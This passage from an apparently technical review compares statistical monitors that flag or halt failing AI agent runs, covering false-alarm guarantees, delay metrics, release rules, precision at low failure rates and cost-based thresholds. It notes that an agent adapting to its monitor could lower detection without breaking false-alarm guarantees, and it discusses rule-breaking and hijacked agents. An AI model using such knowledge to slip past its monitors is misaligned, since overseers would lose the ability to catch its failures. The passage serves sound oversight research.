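| Normal-mixture confidence sequence | Chance that any interval misses the true rate | The chance of a flag is the same at every step, whatever came before | 58 | 113 |
| E-process with its stake shared among starting times | False alarms per run, at any length | As for the e-process | 23 | 75 |
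| CUSUM, h = 9.0 | False alarms in runs of up to 400 steps | As for the e-process | 58 | 58 |
| CUSUM, threshold from whole runs of 400 steps (h about 6.2) | False alarms, averaged over new runs and calibration sets | New healthy runs are exchangeable with past ones | 40 | 40 |

Among the methods that keep monitoring to the end of the run, the e-process is fastest to detect a failure that is present from the start, and the calibrated CUSUM is fastest to detect one that begins late.

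### How delay figures mislead

The two CUSUM rows describe the same monitor, and the second is faster only because its lower threshold allows more false alarms. Delays can be meaningfully compared across monitors only at the same false-alarm rate, measured on runs that were not used to set the threshold. Matching nominal rates is not enough, because a monitor's actual rate can be higher. In *RESCUE*, a monitor that counts the steps since a robot last made progress had a nominal rate of 5% and an actual rate of just over 7% with both robot models.

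Averaging the delay over caught failures alone can improve a monitor's score when it misses the hard cases. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of monitoring as minimising the false-alarm rate plus a multiple of the average alarm time on caught failures. This sum includes no penalty for misses, so a monitor that caught one blatant failure at step 1 and missed all the others would have a nearly perfect score. The paper's experiments also report detection rates, so the problem is with the formula rather than the results.

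*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, counts each missed failure as a delay of 334 steps, the time left in the run, so monitors that rarely raise an alarm get long average delays. When the fault was a lag in the agent's observations, the detector that ranked runs best had an average delay of 323 steps. The fastest detector averaged 73 steps, but its AUROC was 0.533, hardly better than guessing. It was probably fast because it raised alarms often, whether or not anything was wrong.

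Huang and colleagues measure warning time as the share of the run left at the alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with a miss counted as zero. A simple detector of unusual action counts caught every failure in three of their four collections, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left on average, or at most about three steps. On customer-service tasks, their own monitor caught 99.7% of failures with 17% of the run left when trained to predict failure within three steps. Training it to predict eventual failure instead increased the warning time to 55% of the run but reduced the share of failures caught to 88%.

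If the data record only whether a run failed and not when it went wrong, any alarm in a failed run counts as a detection, even if the agent was still working properly. Suppose a monitor in the flag example halts at the first flag, and the failure begins at step 15 of 20. The monitor halts 77% of these runs before the failure begins and 20% once it has begun, so 97% count as detections. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which covers faulty sensors, counts such early alarms as false alarms. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) leaves them out of the average delay, where they would appear as negative numbers. In the example, leaving them out gives an average delay of 1.5 steps, but that average covers only 20% of the failing runs.

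An alarm can also come too late to help. *RESCUE* restores saved states of a simulated robot and reruns them to find the last point at which the task was still likely to succeed. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had any point from which simply continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%, and the last such point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. A scripted recovery movement raised the number of recoverable failures to 33 and the median to step 64. The steps-since-progress monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average. But the last recoverable point came so early that an alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so a monitor's lateness needs to be judged against that baseline.

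### A false-alarm limit does not limit misses

Every guarantee in the comparison table concerns healthy runs, so even a monitor whose verifier gives random scores can meet the false-alarm limits. For the same reason, an agent that adapts to its monitor can lower the detection rate without affecting the false-alarm guarantee.

Limiting missed failures also requires data from failed runs, as Agia noted. Schirmer and colleagues treat these misses as a separate risk with its own calibration. In the flag example with 20-step tasks, halting at the third flag catches 96% of failing runs but also halts 32% of healthy ones. No halting rule can limit both errors to 5% in this example, because a rule that halts at most 5% of healthy runs catches at most 77% of failing ones. The designer would need longer runs or a better checker to meet both limits.

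### Releasing output only when the evidence favours it

An operator more worried about missed failures can reverse the test. The null hypothesis is then that the run is failing, and the system withholds the run's output until there is enough evidence against that. The limit a now applies to releasing bad output, and good runs may have their output delayed or never released.

In the flag example, a healthy run adds an average of 0.116 units of evidence per step against the hypothesis that the run is failing. With a 5% limit, release therefore takes about 26 steps on average and requires at least 12 quiet steps in a row, so a healthy 10-step run would never deliver its output. The design also works only if the output can be held back until release, as a finished program can. It doesn't help with actions that take effect during the run, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

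In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) apply this design to a language model that writes programs. After each attempt, a verifier runs 30 visible tests, and the system either releases the program or lets the model try again, up to ten times. The null hypothesis is that the task is infeasible, meaning that this combination of model and verifier cannot produce a reliable solution.

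To judge a score, they compare it with a pool of scores from past programs that were wrong but did well on the visible tests. If the pool has n scores, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high as the current one) / (n + 1)

A betting function turns each p-value into a factor, an e-process multiplies the factors, and the system releases the program when the product reaches 1/a. Limiting the pool to the harder failures matters because, when it contained every wrong program, ordinary scores looked better than they should have and the p-values were too small.

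The main pool had 170 scores, of which 24 were perfect. Even a program that passes all 30 visible tests therefore gets a p-value of 25/171 = 0.146, so a single attempt can't justify release at a 10% limit, though repeated good scores can.

Cho and Sun tested the rules on 178 programming tasks, using 70 hidden tests to decide whether a program was correct. They counted a task as infeasible if none of the ten attempts was correct:

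| Release rule | Infeasible tasks released (of 30) | Feasible tasks released (of 148) | Wrong programs among feasible releases | Average attempt at release, feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | 77% | 78% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Visible score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 3% | 2.5 |
| Single p-value, 20% limit | 7% | 99% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Single p-value, 10% limit | 0% | 0% | none released | none released |
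| E-process, 20% limit | 3% | 80% | 0% | 4.3 |
| E-process, 10% limit | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| E-process, 5% limit | 0% | 74% | 0.9% | 7.2 |

In total, the stability rule delivered 134 correct programs and 11 wrong ones, while the e-process with a 10% limit delivered 114 correct programs and no wrong ones. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Because there were only 30 infeasible tasks, the e-process's true false-release rate could still be as high as about 10%.

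The guarantee assumes that, on an infeasible task, each new score is no more likely to be high than a random draw from the pool, whatever the earlier scores were. A model that keeps submitting the same mistake breaks this assumption. On one infeasible task, the program passed 29 of the 30 visible tests at every attempt, and each attempt multiplied the evidence by 1.185. After ten attempts the evidence reached 5.5, above the threshold of 5 for a 20% limit, so this task is the single false release in the table. At the same rate, the evidence would have crossed the threshold of 10 for a 10% limit at attempt 14, so the cap on attempts prevented a false release at that limit.

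Cho and Sun give a bound for small departures from the assumption. If each factor is at most 2 and each p-value's distribution is off by at most 5 percentage points, a 10% limit becomes 26% over ten attempts and 67% over twenty.

### When failures are rare

Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 50% detection rate. In 10,000 runs it halts 50 of the 100 failing runs and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 50 of its 545 alarms, about 9%, are real. With π for the share of runs that fail and d for the detection rate,

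share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

This monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% for half its alarms to be real. By the delay formula, this tenfold reduction adds 15 steps to the detection delay in the flag example, and on short tasks it also makes the monitor miss more failures. When tasks last 20 steps and 1% of runs fail, the one-boundary test with a threshold of 20 catches 62% of failures, and 23% of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold to 100 increases the share of real alarms to 60% but reduces the share of failures caught to 35%.

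Test collections usually contain a far higher share of failures than everyday use does, so monitors are less precise in use than in testing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, evaluated failure detectors on 660 customer-service runs, of which 596 had failed. Because precision drops when failures are rare, they recommend using these detectors to rank runs for human review.

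*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that break their rules, reports precision, the share of alarms that are real, for a collection in which 8.1% of runs are violations. A language-model judge caught 95% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, so its precision was about 60%. A pattern-matching monitor caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so its precision was only 9%. If violations made up 1% of runs, the judge's precision would fall to about 15%.

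Hijacked agents may be rarer still. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every real one if 2% of runs were attacked, and about 250 if 0.1% were. The detectors also flagged tricky harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so precision depended on which harmless runs were in the test.

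### Controlling the share of false alarms across many runs

An operator with many runs may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the chance of an alarm on any one healthy run. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, counting it as zero when there are no alarms. The e-BH procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen limit α. With K runs, the operator finds the largest k such that at least k runs have an e-value of K/(αk) or more, and flags those k runs. Gauthier and colleagues' rule for four accounts, described earlier, has the same form.

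If e-BH flags k of the K runs, each healthy run among them adds 1/k to the share of flags that are false alarms. Every flagged run has an e-value of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/K times that e-value. A healthy run's e-value averages at most 1, so each healthy run adds at most α/K to the expected share of false alarms. There are at most K healthy runs, so the expected share is at most α. The proof doesn't require independence, so runs can share a model, a verifier or a faulty tool.

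*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proves that the limit holds at every stopping time if the monitor keeps an e-process for each stream. It also proves that if all the streams are healthy, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) studies the same procedure for many hypotheses at once. Using it this way is difficult because each e-process must stay valid even if the decision to stop depends on what happened in the other runs.

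The thresholds are very hard to reach in time to halt a short run. With 1,000 runs and a 10% limit, flagging a single run requires an e-value of 10,000, and flagging ten requires at least 1,000 for each. In the flag example, a failing run takes about 45 steps to reach 1,000, and only 12% of failing runs reach it within 20 steps. If ten of the 1,000 runs were failing, the procedure would usually flag none of them. It is better suited to choosing which of many deployed agents to investigate, since evidence about each agent can accumulate over hundreds of runs.

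### Setting the threshold from costs

None of the methods provides a reason to set α at 5%. The right value depends on how much harm a halt and a missed failure would each do, and on whether halting helps.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives the rule for a single decision. A system should hand over to a person if its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of handing over)/(cost of an error). If an error costs 20 times as much as a handover, the cutoff is 95%. A system that overestimates its chance of being right by four percentage points would in effect use a cutoff of 91%.

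For a halting monitor, the same reasoning leads to the Bayesian threshold described earlier, which was 99 when 1% of runs fail and the two errors are equally harmful. If a failure is 20 times as harmful as a halt, the threshold falls to 5.2, well below the conventional 20. The rule ignores the option of waiting, which can be valuable if another step would show whether the run is failing and the harm is not immediate.

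It also assumes that intervening prevents the error. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of alarms in business processes, accounts for the benefit of a successful intervention and the cost of compensating for an unnecessary one. Thresholds tuned to those costs on past records did significantly better than a predetermined probability cutoff.

Interventions on language-model agents can do more harm than good even when the monitor is accurate. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 to predict failure during a run. When it did, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several facts, this cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's almost unchanged. They express the condition for a net gain as

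share of runs that fail > D / (R + D)

where R is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and D is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, R was 12% and D was 56%, so intervening would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did, and the success rate rose by a few percentage points. A monitor that only stops runs has R = 0, so it can never raise the success rate, and CURA's fell by eight points under hard stopping. The case for halting therefore has to rest on the time saved or the harm avoided.

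*RESCUE* works out when the time saved is enough for a robot that resets and tries again after each halt. A reset costs 1 unit, and a typical successful run takes time worth 0.1 units. The highest false-alarm rate at which halting pays is

π/(1 − π) × (time cost saved per failing run) / (extra cost of a false alarm)

For the steps-since-progress monitor on one robot model, 13.7% of runs failed. Halting saved an average of 0.079 units per failing run, while a false alarm lost 1.24 units because the robot had to reset and start again. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its rate was 7.25%, so the operator would have done better without it. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%. A timer that stopped every run at step 168 did about as well as never intervening.

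These figures count only time, and every failure in the simulations was a robot running out of time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the same calculation would allow a false-alarm rate of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. Responding to alarms with the gentler scripted recovery movement instead of a reset cut the extra time the monitors added by a factor of between 3 and 13, though on the two main sets of tasks no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

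If people review the alarms, each alarm also affects how well they handle the next one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as cases pile up, so the best threshold depends on how many alarms the monitor has already sent them. An operator with two reviewers and 545 alarms a day, as in the example above, might catch more failures by raising the threshold.
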